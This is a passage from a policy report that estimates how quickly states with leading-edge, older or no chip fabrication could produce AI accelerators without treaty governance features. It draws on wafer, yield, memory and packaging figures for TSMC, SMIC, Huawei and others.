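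If AI cut Jalapeño's design time from nine months to one, the time to the first chip would fall from about 15 months to seven. Eliminating the remaining month of design would save at most one more. AI agents don't yet speed up mask delivery or wafer fabrication, so those stages will increasingly determine the lead time.

### Harder to omit, harder to audit

Putting a feature on the AI chip's die adds the most to the time a state needs to make chips without it, because the state then has to wait for masks and wafers, which took OpenAI about six months. Going from one block to 10,000 adds more design and checking, but AI is making that work faster. Distributed blocks mainly help by protecting chips after they leave the factory and by hindering a state that controls a factory but lacks the design files. No placement helps if the state can go back to an older chip that is nearly as good.

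However, *Technical Options* warns that deep integration would make outside audits difficult and the feature harder to move to other types of accelerator. Rival states can study a separate, open-source guarantee processor without learning how the accelerator works. The paper suggests keeping the guarantee processor in its own clearly marked blocks on the die, with a published design. That would help auditors, but it would also make the processor easier for designers to remove.

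With Petrie's design, auditors would have to check that every route through the chip passes several security blocks. They would need the layout of the whole chip, not just the blocks, and that layout is among its maker's most valuable secrets. China would have to show Huawei's designs to American experts, and the United States would have to show Nvidia's to Chinese experts. Inspectors might still be unable to confirm that a finished chip matches the approved layout.

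Chipmakers also have commercial reasons to resist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that tightening security inside an AI chip can mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, and gives this as a reason to put verification in separate hardware. Petrie accepts that thousands of blocks could complicate the layout, and that a flaw in them could stop legitimate work.

Deep integration would also take longer to introduce. *Technical Options* estimates that adding built-in hardware to all the leading designs would take one to four years. Including the time for older chips to lose their value, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years for chips with the feature to displace those without it in frontier development. Separate parts could be introduced sooner, and states could agree on them more easily, but a state that controls its own assembly line could stop fitting them almost immediately.

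## How long would it take a state with leading-edge fabrication?

A state with leading-edge factories can use production lines that are already running. On the assumptions below, it could make 100,000 H100-class chips without working governance features and install them in servers in about four months if the factory normally adds those features at assembly. It would need about eight months if it went back to an earlier design, and about a year if it had to redesign the die. Wafer capacity accounts for very little of that time.

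### Who has leading-edge factories

Most leading-edge capacity is in Taiwan. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has about 90% (range 85% to 95%) of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below. In the third quarter of 2026, 2 nm chips brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue, 3 nm chips 33% and 5 nm chips 28%, according to the transcript of its earnings call in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

TSMC doesn't publish wafer counts for each node, so these volumes are outside estimates. TechNode reported that 2 nm capacity would reach 100,000 wafers a month (*TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers*, 2026), and a later report by 钛媒体 (*台积电2nm芯片月产能到年底或达12万片*) cites sources who expect up to 120,000 by the end of the year. Sohail (*TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*, 2026) put 3 nm output at up to 175,000 wafers a month, which still fell short of demand. For the 5 nm family, which is used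 to make the H100, Epoch AI's estimates imply about 190,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025.

Samsung in South Korea and Intel, mainly in the United States, have most of the remaining capacity. The United States also has TSMC's first Arizona plant, which now makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. TSMC originally planned the plant as a 5 nm factory making 20,000 wafers a month, according to a 2020 announcement quoted by Cadence. A second Arizona plant, for 3 nm, should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027.

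Japan is about to join this group. TSMC plans to make 3 nm chips at its second Japanese plant from 2028, and the Japanese start-up Rapidus has been aiming for 2 nm production in 2027.

### 100,000 chips take about a day of a large factory's output

An H100 die covers 814 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has a rim of about 3 millimetres that the factory can't use, so the usable diameter *d* is 294 millimetres. A standard approximation for the number of dies of area *A* on a wafer is

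dies per wafer = π*d*²/4*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the dies that the curved edge cuts off. For the H100, this gives 83 − 23 = 60 dies per wafer.

Not all of the dies work. Epoch AI assumes a yield between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%, in its cost estimate for Nvidia's B200, whose two dies are each about as large as an H100's. At 60%, each wafer produces 36 working dies, so 100,000 chips take about 2,800 wafers. They would take 4,200 at a 40% yield and 2,400 at 70%. Packaging ruins more dies, but Epoch AI puts that loss at only 1% to 5% for a mature process.

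TSMC has six "Gigafabs", its name for plants that can process more than 100,000 wafers a month. The 2,800 wafers in the example would be less than 3% of one such plant's monthly output. Fab 18 could already make over a million 5 nm wafers a year in 2020, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Expects 5nm to be 11% of 2020 Wafer Production (sub 16nm)*, so 2,800 wafers are about one day of its output. A plant as small as the one TSMC first planned for Arizona would need about four days.

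The example also needs little packaging capacity, as long as the state has access to Taiwan's. Nearly all leading AI chips use a TSMC process called CoWoS, which mounts the processor and its memory on a shared slice of silicon. An H100-class package covers roughly 1,600 square millimetres, so by the same formula about 26 fit on a packaging wafer. With 3% losses, 100,000 packages take about 4,000 wafers. That is also little more than a day's output for TSMC, whose capacity at the end of 2026 is 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month, according to industry estimates collected by Epoch AI.

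Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so the batch needs 8 million gigabytes. At $15 a gigabyte, Epoch AI's central price for a newer type of HBM, that costs $120 million, or about 1% of the world's HBM sales in the last quarter of 2025.

But packaging and memory are much harder to get than wafers. In 2025 Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 10% of TSMC's leading-edge wafers for AI chips, but 87% of its CoWoS packaging capacity and 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Apple alone probably used more 3 nm-family wafers than all four companies used for AI chips. A state could therefore free enough wafers by delaying some phone processors, but it would have to take most of the packaging and memory from other AI chips.

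Money isn't a serious constraint. Epoch AI estimates that the parts and manufacturing for an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, cost $3,480. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost about $350 million, before servers and networking.

### Where the months go

Wafer processing is the longest stage in the factory. Yinug's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, written for the Semiconductor Industry Association, puts it at 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023* (October 2021) gives about three months at 5 nm and considerably longer at 3 nm.

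TSMC's 5 nm process uses 81 masks, according to TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC*, so three months is slightly more than one day per mask. More machines let a factory process more wafers at once, but each wafer still has to go through every step in order.

A state could speed up a small batch, though. EmbeddedRelated explains that wafers spend most of their time in a factory waiting, and the factory can move urgent ones to the front of each queue. The low estimate below assumes this cuts processing to eight weeks.

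Testing the wafers and cutting them into dies then takes one to four weeks in Epoch AI's model. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more weeks, with a range of six to ten. ECIA, an electronics trade association, gives four to eight weeks for final assembly and testing, but that figure covers chips in general, most of which have much simpler packages than an AI accelerator.

The HBM has to arrive before packaging starts. A state that begins collecting memory when it starts the wafers has two to five months, which should be enough if it can divert existing supplies. If it had to wait for newly made HBM, the memory could arrive after the processors and delay packaging.

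Finally, the estimate allows two to eight weeks for building and installing servers, and assumes that a data centre with enough power and cooling is ready. Building one could take longer than making the chips.

The table applies these figures to a redesigned die. The design and mask estimates draw on OpenAI's Jalapeño accelerator and the other cases in the previous section.

| Stage (weeks) | Low | Central | High | Basis |
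|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing and checking the design | 4 | 16 | 39 | Assumption; high figure from Jalapeño's revision |
| Making masks | 2 | 4 | 8 | Assumption |
| Processing the first wafers | 8 | 14 | 20 | Industry figures; low figure assumed |
| Testing and cutting wafers | 1 | 2 | 4 | Epoch AI's range; central figure assumed |
| Packaging and final testing | 6 | 8 | 10 | Epoch AI |
| Finishing the other chips | 1 | 2 | 6 | Assumption: 12,000, 6,000 or 2,000 wafers a month |
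| Building and installing servers | 2 | 4 | 8 | Assumption |
| **Total** | **24** | **50** | **95** | |

In the central case, the stages from mask making to the first packaged chip take 28 weeks in total, slightly longer than the roughly six months Jalapeño took.

Finishing the other chips accounts for only two of the 50 weeks, so doubling the speed of the production line would save one week. For a million chips, this step would take 20 weeks instead of two, bringing the total to 68. The state could shorten this by using more wafers, but a million chips also need about 40,000 packaging wafers, or 40% of a month's CoWoS capacity.

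### Three starting points

The total depends heavily on how much the state has to redo.

| Starting point | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature added only at assembly | 4 weeks | 16 weeks | 48 weeks |
| Retained earlier design | 18 weeks | 34 weeks | 56 weeks |
| Redesigned die | 24 weeks | 50 weeks | 95 weeks |

**If the feature is added only at assembly**, the low estimate assumes the state has a stock of packaged chips that don't yet have their guarantee processors and enclosures. It then needs two weeks to adapt the boards and firmware, and two more to install the chips. In the central estimate, the state has finished wafers but still has to test and package them. In the high estimate, inspectors have already counted that stock, so the state must start with new wafers and a slow production line.

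Large stocks of finished chips do build up. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, seven times as many as the example needs. If a treaty let manufacturers wait until just before sale to add governance features, the chips in a stock like that would not have them yet. Requiring manufacturers to add the features before packaging would rule out the four-week case.

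**Retained earlier design.** The low estimate assumes that the state kept the old masks, while the other two assume that it has only the data files and must order new masks. TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to support 3 nm production, so the capacity for H100-era designs is shrinking. That capacity would have to shrink by well over 90% to prevent production of a batch of 2,800 wafers.

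Estimates for a redesigned die vary most because the time for design and checking is so uncertain. If AI agents cut that time from 16 weeks to four, the central total would fall from 50 weeks to 38. A serious fault in the first chips would add at least 18 weeks, plus the time to find and correct it. A state in a hurry might therefore choose a cautious revision or an older chip, even if a new design would perform better.

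All these estimates assume that the state controls every production stage or that its suppliers keep cooperating. No country has the entire supply chain, so it matters which parts each one lacks.

### What each country would lack

Taiwan has the best position in processors and packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC's CoWoS packaging at comparable scale or yield. But Taiwan relies on ASML for EUV machines and on mostly American software for chip design. The two largest HBM producers are South Korean. The third, Micron, is American, although it makes much of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan. Taiwan's government might be able to take over Micron's local plants, but it would need the staff to keep working.

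South Korea comes closest to having every production stage on its own territory. Samsung makes leading-edge processors, HBM and advanced packages, and SK Hynix makes more HBM. But South Korea has less experience and lower volume in leading accelerators, nearly all of which TSMC makes. Moving an existing design from TSMC to Samsung would also mean redoing the layout, because each foundry has its own rules for how circuits must be drawn. A state that did this would start from the bottom row of the table even if the design were old.

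The United States has Nvidia and other leading chip designers, the main suppliers of design software, and growing wafer production in Arizona. It has much less capacity for the later stages of production. I-Connect007 reported that Blackwell wafers made in Arizona would still go to Taiwan for packaging, because all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were there. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant in Arizona that should open in 2027 or 2028. Intel has its own advanced packaging in New Mexico, but engineers would have to redesign a CoWoS chip's package to use it. Most HBM is also made abroad.

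An American programme that lost access to Taiwan would have finished wafers but little capacity to package them. If it could package 1,000 wafers a month at home, a hundredth of TSMC's capacity, it would need four months to finish 100,000 chips, instead of the two weeks in the central estimate.

ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in California, so the United States could also disrupt the supply of new machines to everyone else. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals for EUV printing. Any of these countries could make it hard for another to expand its chip industry, but they might not be able to stop a factory that already has its machines and supplies.

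### How long a factory could run without its suppliers

Ordinary stocks of chemicals and gases would cover a small batch. A Gigafab with enough for one day of normal production could process more than 3,000 wafers, which is all the example needs. With a month's supply, it could make a million H100-class chips a year for about three and a half years, if it made nothing else and the materials didn't expire. Some would expire sooner, so the real limit is probably closer to a year.

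TSMC's accounts make it hard to judge how much it holds. Its inventory stood at 82 days in the third quarter of 2026, according to the transcript from 张. That figure also counts unfinished wafers, which may make up most of it because a wafer takes about three months to process.

The example needs very little time on EUV machines, which are the obvious weak point because they need frequent maintenance and ASML is the only supplier. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2021 that ten machines could support about 15,000 3 nm wafers a month, with 30 to 35 EUV exposures per wafer, or roughly 48,000 exposures per machine per month. TechRadar reports that the 5 nm process uses EUV for more than ten layers. If it uses EUV for 15, the example's 2,800 wafers need 42,000 exposures, which one machine could do in less than a month. One machine could also support production of a million chips a year.

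A large factory has many such machines and could take parts from some to repair the others. It also needs hundreds of other machines, mostly from American, Japanese and Dutch companies, but it has several of most types and would be using only a small part of its capacity. Under the central estimate for a retained design, the factory has to run for about four months. A factory with experienced engineers could very likely do that without outside service. This would change if ASML could disable its machines remotely, and a treaty could require that ability.

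HBM would probably run out first, at least in Taiwan. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of Nvidia's inventory to GPUs and assumes that about half of the GPU raw materials are HBM. At $15 a gigabyte, that HBM would total about 95 million gigabytes, enough for 1.2 million chips with 80 gigabytes each. If all of it were in Taiwan and worked with the chosen design, it would be enough for 12 batches of 100,000 chips, or about 14 months of production at a million chips a year.

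A state could also stockpile HBM. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that Samsung exported about seven million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before US export controls took effect. At 16 gigabytes a stack, that would be enough for 1.4 million chips with as much memory as an H100, although the memory was an older, slower type.

A state would need chip-design software to redesign the die, but little or none to use a retained design. Companies usually buy software licences for several years, so a state could finish a revision before most licences expired, unless the suppliers could cancel them remotely.

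| If partners withdraw | 100,000 chips | A million chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and gases | Ordinary stocks are enough | Perhaps a year, limited by expiry |
| EUV machines | One working machine is enough | One must keep working, using parts from others |
| HBM, for a state without its own | Stocks could be enough | About 14 months with a stock like Nvidia's |
| Packaging, for a state without its own | Months of delay or more | Not possible until it builds a plant |

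Interdependence therefore protects the other parties well when the violating state lacks an entire production stage or needs many millions of chips. It does little to stop a state that already has the factory, packaging capacity and a stock of memory from making a single batch of 100,000 chips.

The gaps are also getting smaller. Besides building new plants in Arizona, TSMC is considering sites in Texas and has discussed working with Elon Musk's Terafab project. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said TSMC would have to operate any shared factory. But once TSMC's engineers, the packaging plants and enough memory are in the country, a foreign government can no longer stop production by blocking shipments.

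A violating state might not act alone. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands already cooperate closely on chips, and together they have every stage of the supply chain. None of them can make accelerators alone, but in a treaty between that group and China, this would reassure China only if it believed that at least one of them would refuse to help.

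## How long would it take a state with trailing-edge fabrication?

A state without EUV machines can still make AI accelerators, but it gets fewer good chips from each wafer and each chip does less work per watt. In China, Huawei already designs accelerators that SMIC can manufacture, and no agreement requires governance features in them. Unless China adopts these features, it has nothing to remove, and the time it needs to build an unmonitored cluster depends on how fast it makes chips. At Huawei's estimated 2026 rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about six weeks and a million would take about 14 months.

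### How a factory prints fine patterns without EUV

Factories without EUV use deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. The most advanced DUV machines, called immersion machines, shine light through a layer of water to focus it better. Their light has a wavelength of 193 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV, so a single exposure can't draw lines nearly as close together as EUV can.

Factories can get around this with multipatterning, which means printing a coarse pattern and deriving a finer one from it. In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the factory coats the sides of each printed line, removes the line to leave only the coatings, and then repeats the process, so that one line becomes four. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip made on N+3, SMIC's newest process, for *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* They inferred that SMIC prints lines 128 nm apart and divides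 that spacing by four, which puts the transistors' smallest structures 32 nm apart.

Each round adds steps, and every new pattern has to line up with the ones below it. TrendForce (2025) notes that alignment errors raise the defect rate. It also relays an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm-class wafers could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 33%. That estimate reached TrendForce third-hand, so it is only a rough guide.

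According to Epoch AI, SMIC's N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, which matches TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia's Rubin uses, fits 224 million. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds that N+3 falls well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. China is therefore between the two categories, far ahead of a state limited to 28 nm but several years behind Taiwan.

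SMIC has done better on density than on efficiency. Ahmad and Wagner report that Apple's low-power processor core is 20% faster at integer arithmetic than Huawei's best core while drawing 1 watt to Huawei's 4.5. Apple's core therefore does more than five times as much work per watt, though some of the difference comes from its better design.

### What each older node costs

Old nodes are not especially expensive per transistor. In *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated the foundry price of a large chip with the same number of transistors at each node: about $450 at 28 nm, $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm. The 28 nm chip uses 11 times the area but costs only about twice as much, because 28 nm wafers are much cheaper.

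The larger penalties are the extra chips and electricity needed. Nvidia's specifications show this fairly well because the dies of its flagship processors have stayed at a little over 800 square millimetres since 2017. The speeds in the table are peak 16-bit rates in teraflops (trillions of operations a second).

| Chip | Process | Speed | Power | Chips per H100-equivalent | Chip power per H100-equivalent |
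|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 5 nm family | 989 | 700 W | 1 | 0.7 kW |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 312 | 400 W | 3.2 | 1.3 kW |
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 125 | 300 W | 7.9 | 2.4 kW |
| Hypothetical | 28 nm | 50 | 300 W | 20 | 6 kW |

The last row is an estimate. A 28 nm die holds about half as many transistors as a 12 nm die of the same size, and each operation takes perhaps twice the energy, so a V100 redrawn at 28 nm would do about half the work at the same power. The estimate is slightly lower than that to allow for slower circuits. The table overstates the effect of the process alone, because Nvidia's designs improved along with it. A state that copied a modern design onto an old process would get somewhat better performance than the chips originally made on that process.

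### Yield, and why Huawei made its dies smaller

Outsiders can only estimate SMIC's yields. In *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, Lapedus quotes the consultant Sam Wang, who estimated yields of 46% to 25% at the 7 nm class for three Huawei chips, ranging from a phone processor to a large accelerator. His estimates for a 5 nm-class process were 36% to 15%. An analyst at TD Cowen thought the yield on SMIC's "5.5 nm" pilot line was below 20%.

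Large dies suffer most, because a single defect can ruin the whole die. If defects fall at random with an average of *D* per square centimetre, the share of good dies of area *A* is

yield = e^(−*DA*)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. If 70% of those dies work, *D* is about 0.26, and only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. At the same *D*, 18% of the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator would work, as would 35% of the roughly 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Each accelerator combines two dies. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield, since TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies and the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

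With these figures, a wafer holds about 137 Ascend 950 dies, of which 48 work. That is enough for 24 chips, or 19 if packaging ruins a fifth of them, the loss Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascends. Each 950 is about half as fast as an H100, so the wafer produces around 10 H100-equivalents, compared with about 35 from a TSMC wafer of H100s.

At 10 H100-equivalents per wafer, 100,000 would require roughly 10,000 wafers and a million would require 100,000. TrendForce, citing Nikkei, puts China's output at the 7 nm and 5 nm classes below 20,000 wafers a month in early 2026. 3DTested gives a projection of 60,000 a month for SMIC's advanced nodes by 2026, but that may include older processes or capacity that isn't fully in use. Even at 20,000 wafers a month, making 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about two weeks if every wafer went to Huawei's accelerators.

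Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that SMIC's 7nm capacity is a more immediate limit on China than design skill. SMIC as a whole ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026 (文, 2026, *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*), so it has few idle machines. But a government that urgently wanted accelerators could redirect wafers to them from phones and from Huawei's competitors. It would then face a memory shortage.

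### Memory sets the production rate

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship. Epoch AI built the estimate from the memory Huawei can get:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
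| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The total matches Huawei's expectations, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. The mix is less certain, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

More than a third of the computing power comes from the 910C, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile used to make it to run out this year. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then make around a million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM alone.

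The 950PR shows how a state can get around an HBM shortage. Its memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei markets it for processing language model prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic per byte of data. It would probably be a poor choice for training a large model.

Huawei's published roadmap looks more impressive than these production figures. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company has moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Huawei says each 960 will be about twice as fast as a 950. According to *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (Открытые системы, 2026), the company says a system of 4,096 such chips will reach 8 exaflops at 8-bit precision and have up to a petabyte of HBM. Each chip would then have almost exactly the 8-bit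 speed of an H100 and up to 244 gigabytes of HBM.

A fully equipped 960 is twice as fast as a 950DT with 96 gigabytes but needs two and a half times the memory. As long as HBM is the limit, switching to the new chip would therefore not increase the total computing power Huawei can make, and might reduce it slightly. Huawei admits that supply can't keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight supplies of components.

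### Time to 100,000 and to a million

The table divides each target by the annual production rate. It assumes that the rate stays constant and that all of Huawei's output goes toward the target. It adds no lead time because the production line is already running and its chips have no governance features.

| Supply | H100-equivalents a year | Time for 100,000 | Time for a million |
|---|---|---|---|
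| 2026, all memory sources | 880,000 | 1.4 months | 14 months |
| 2026, Chinese memory of both kinds | 500,000 | 2.4 months | 2 years |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | 10 months | 8 years |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | 1,000,000 | 1.2 months | 12 months |

The third row is the most relevant to a state that wants to train models and has lost its foreign suppliers, but it also goes out of date fastest. If CXMT expands as SemiAnalysis expects, the time needed to make 100,000 falls from 10 months to about five weeks within two years. Epoch AI sketches an optimistic scenario in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 1 to 1.5 million a month.

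A state that diverted only a tenth of its output, hoping nobody would notice, would need ten times as long. At the 2026 rate from all sources, collecting 100,000 would take 14 months.

These are peak speeds, and Ascends achieve a smaller share of their peak in practice than Nvidia's chips do. Epoch AI attributes much of this to Huawei's software, which is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Frontier Chinese labs still trained largely on Nvidia chips in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If Ascends reach two-thirds of the utilisation of H100s, all the times in the table grow by half. This gap should shrink as Chinese labs gain experience.

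A cluster of this size wouldn't be unusual for China. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### The extra electricity

The A100 is a reasonable proxy for the power use of a 7 nm-class accelerator. It draws 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.7 for an H100. If servers, networking and cooling double the power needed, 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 250 megawatts, compared with 140 for H100s. A million would take 2.5 gigawatts instead of 1.4.

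Running the larger cluster for a year uses about 10 terawatt-hours more than getting the same computing power from H100s. China generates roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, so the extra electricity is about 0.1% of its supply. The extra demand is a bigger problem for secrecy than for supply, since a larger power connection is harder to hide.

### If China adopted the features and then left

Suppose instead that China joins an agreement, builds governance features into its Ascend chips and later decides to leave them out. It could avoid a redesign by going back to an earlier Ascend design without the features.

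A state with trailing-edge fabrication would still have to wait for new chips if the governance features were on the die. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an Ascend chip. SMIC's processors may take longer because of the extra patterning, so six months is a safer assumption. With a month for masks and a month to install the chips, the first ones would start working after about eight months. At the 2028 rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would take nine months, and a million would take about 20 months.

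A leading-edge state that goes back to an earlier design needs about eight months to produce 100,000 chips, on the previous section's central estimate. China's older equipment adds only about a month to that. For a million chips, China needs about 20 months instead of 12, and the gap keeps growing with the number of chips.

If Huawei keeps its promise to double the speed of each generation, going back two generations would leave China with chips a quarter as fast as its current ones. The lost speed matters less while memory is the limiting factor, because the slower chips also need less memory.

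Other countries would have less leverage over China than over Taiwan or South Korea, because they have already cut China off from EUV machines and from new foreign HBM, apart from what smugglers bring in. Their strongest remaining threat concerns DUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) points out that ASML machines already installed in China produce all its advanced chips. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban companies from servicing those machines at SMIC, Huawei and three other firms.

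A service ban would probably reduce production gradually over a year or more, which is too slow to stop a batch of 100,000 chips. Chinese factories have been preparing for a ban with third-party engineers and grey-market parts. They also have plenty of machines to take parts from, since China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

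### When China might make its own machines

More DUV lithography machines would let China make more 7 nm-class chips, and EUV machines would let it make better chips.

DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had delivered its first five immersion DUV machines. The company plans about 20 for 2027, while ASML deploys around 130 in a typical year. The machines reportedly print 28 nm-class features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm with multipatterning. But Tom's Hardware notes that many critical parts come from Japan, and that the first machines are for testing production lines, not volume output.

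Forecasts differ on how soon this will matter. The bank UBS expects high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Low and colleagues use ASML's history as their baseline and predict the mid-2030s, but for a more demanding milestone, the large-scale commercial use of Chinese machines to make 7 nm chips. A factory can own a machine for years before it runs well enough for that.

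China is expanding chip production without waiting for domestic chipmaking machines. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* describes new factories, backed by Huawei and local governments, with a target of 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, can reportedly make 7 nm chips too, and heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions output of several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. At 10 H100-equivalents per wafer, 100,000 wafers a month would be enough for about a million H100-equivalents a month, if memory supply kept up. Most of this production would need imported machines, so meeting the target depends heavily on export controls.

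EUV is much further away. In early 2025 China completed a prototype that generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip by the latest reports. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, though people familiar with the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The light source is one of the main difficulties. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production machines reach roughly 600. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt source made mostly from Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put that source three to five years from mass production.

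It would also take China years to get from a first chip to commercial production. ASML had arguably pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006, but commercial production with EUV began only in 2019. Low and colleagues therefore take the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of Chinese EUV at commercial scale, and UBS thinks it unlikely within a decade. China may well be faster than these baselines, because it knows which approach worked for ASML and AI could do a growing share of the engineering. Even so, China's breakout time in the next few years depends far more on CXMT's memory than on EUV.

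### A state limited to 28 nm or older

Most countries with chip factories are much further behind than China. Tata Electronics and Taiwan's PSMC planned India's first large plant, in Dholera, to make 50,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and older nodes. Russia's main chipmaker, Mikron, has produced chips at 90 nm and older nodes.

Neither country could match the leading AI companies this way, but a country could violate an agreement without matching them. The next table uses the hypothetical 28 nm chip from above, with 36 working dies per wafer and 40% utilisation, and again doubles the chip power to account for servers and cooling. The first row is for a training run that reaches the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and the second is for one that reaches the EU's threshold.

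| Goal | Chips | Wafers | Share of a 50,000-wafer plant | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP in two months | 10,000 | 280 | A few hours | 6 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP in a month | 200,000 | 5,600 | 3 days | 120 MW |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 2 million | 56,000 | 5 weeks | 1.2 GW |
| 1 million H100-equivalents | 20 million | 560,000 | 11 months | 12 GW |

The number of wafers is manageable in every row, but other requirements rule out the larger clusters. A cluster equal to a million H100s would need the output of about ten large nuclear reactors, and someone would have to mount, connect and maintain 20 million processors.

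Even 2 million chips would be very hard to use for one training run. If each chip fails once in five years on average, such a cluster would lose one every 79 seconds, while 100,000 H100s would lose one every 26 minutes. The work would also have to be divided into 20 times as many pieces, and the chips would spend more of their time exchanging data. Real performance would fall well below the figures in the table.

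Memory is less of a problem for this state than for Huawei. A chip with a twentieth of an H100's speed needs only a twentieth of its memory bandwidth, about 170 gigabytes a second. Ordinary graphics memory can supply that, and Nvidia's 28 nm chips used it a decade ago. The state would therefore not need HBM or advanced packaging, the two parts of the supply chain that other countries can most easily cut off. It would still have to import graphics memory, but this is hard to control because it is a mass-market product.

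A state that already has a working 28 nm factory would need roughly two to four years to build a cluster of 10,000 to 200,000 chips. Most of that time would go into design, which normally takes 18 to 36 months, although OpenAI did it in nine. India has many skilled chip designers, though most work for foreign companies. Manufacturing the first chips might take four to six months, since the 28 nm process has fewer steps than leading-edge ones. Writing software for the new accelerator and building the servers could take another six months to a year.

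A 90 nm die holds about a tenth as many transistors as a 28 nm die of the same size, so the smallest goal in the table would take about 100,000 chips instead of 10,000. Each operation also uses several times the energy, so the chips would need perhaps 30 megawatts. Russia could supply that much power, but it would be easier to get 500 smuggled H100s, which do the same work.

A treaty that regulates only advanced chips would therefore leave a small gap at the old nodes. This gap matters if the limit on training is as low as 10^24 FLOP, but hardly matters if the parties are worried about clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents or more. A state limited to 28 nm would need several years to build such a cluster and over a gigawatt to run it, and its competitors would have better chips throughout.

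## How long would it take a state with no fabrication, or with only a design team?

A state without a chip factory has three ways to get accelerators that lack governance features. It can build a factory, which takes roughly four and a half to eight years and would probably give it only outdated chips. It can have a foreign foundry make its own design, which takes at least eight months and works only if the foundry colludes or doesn't realise what it is making. Or it can buy finished chips from a state that makes them and have them running in one to three months.

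### Building a factory

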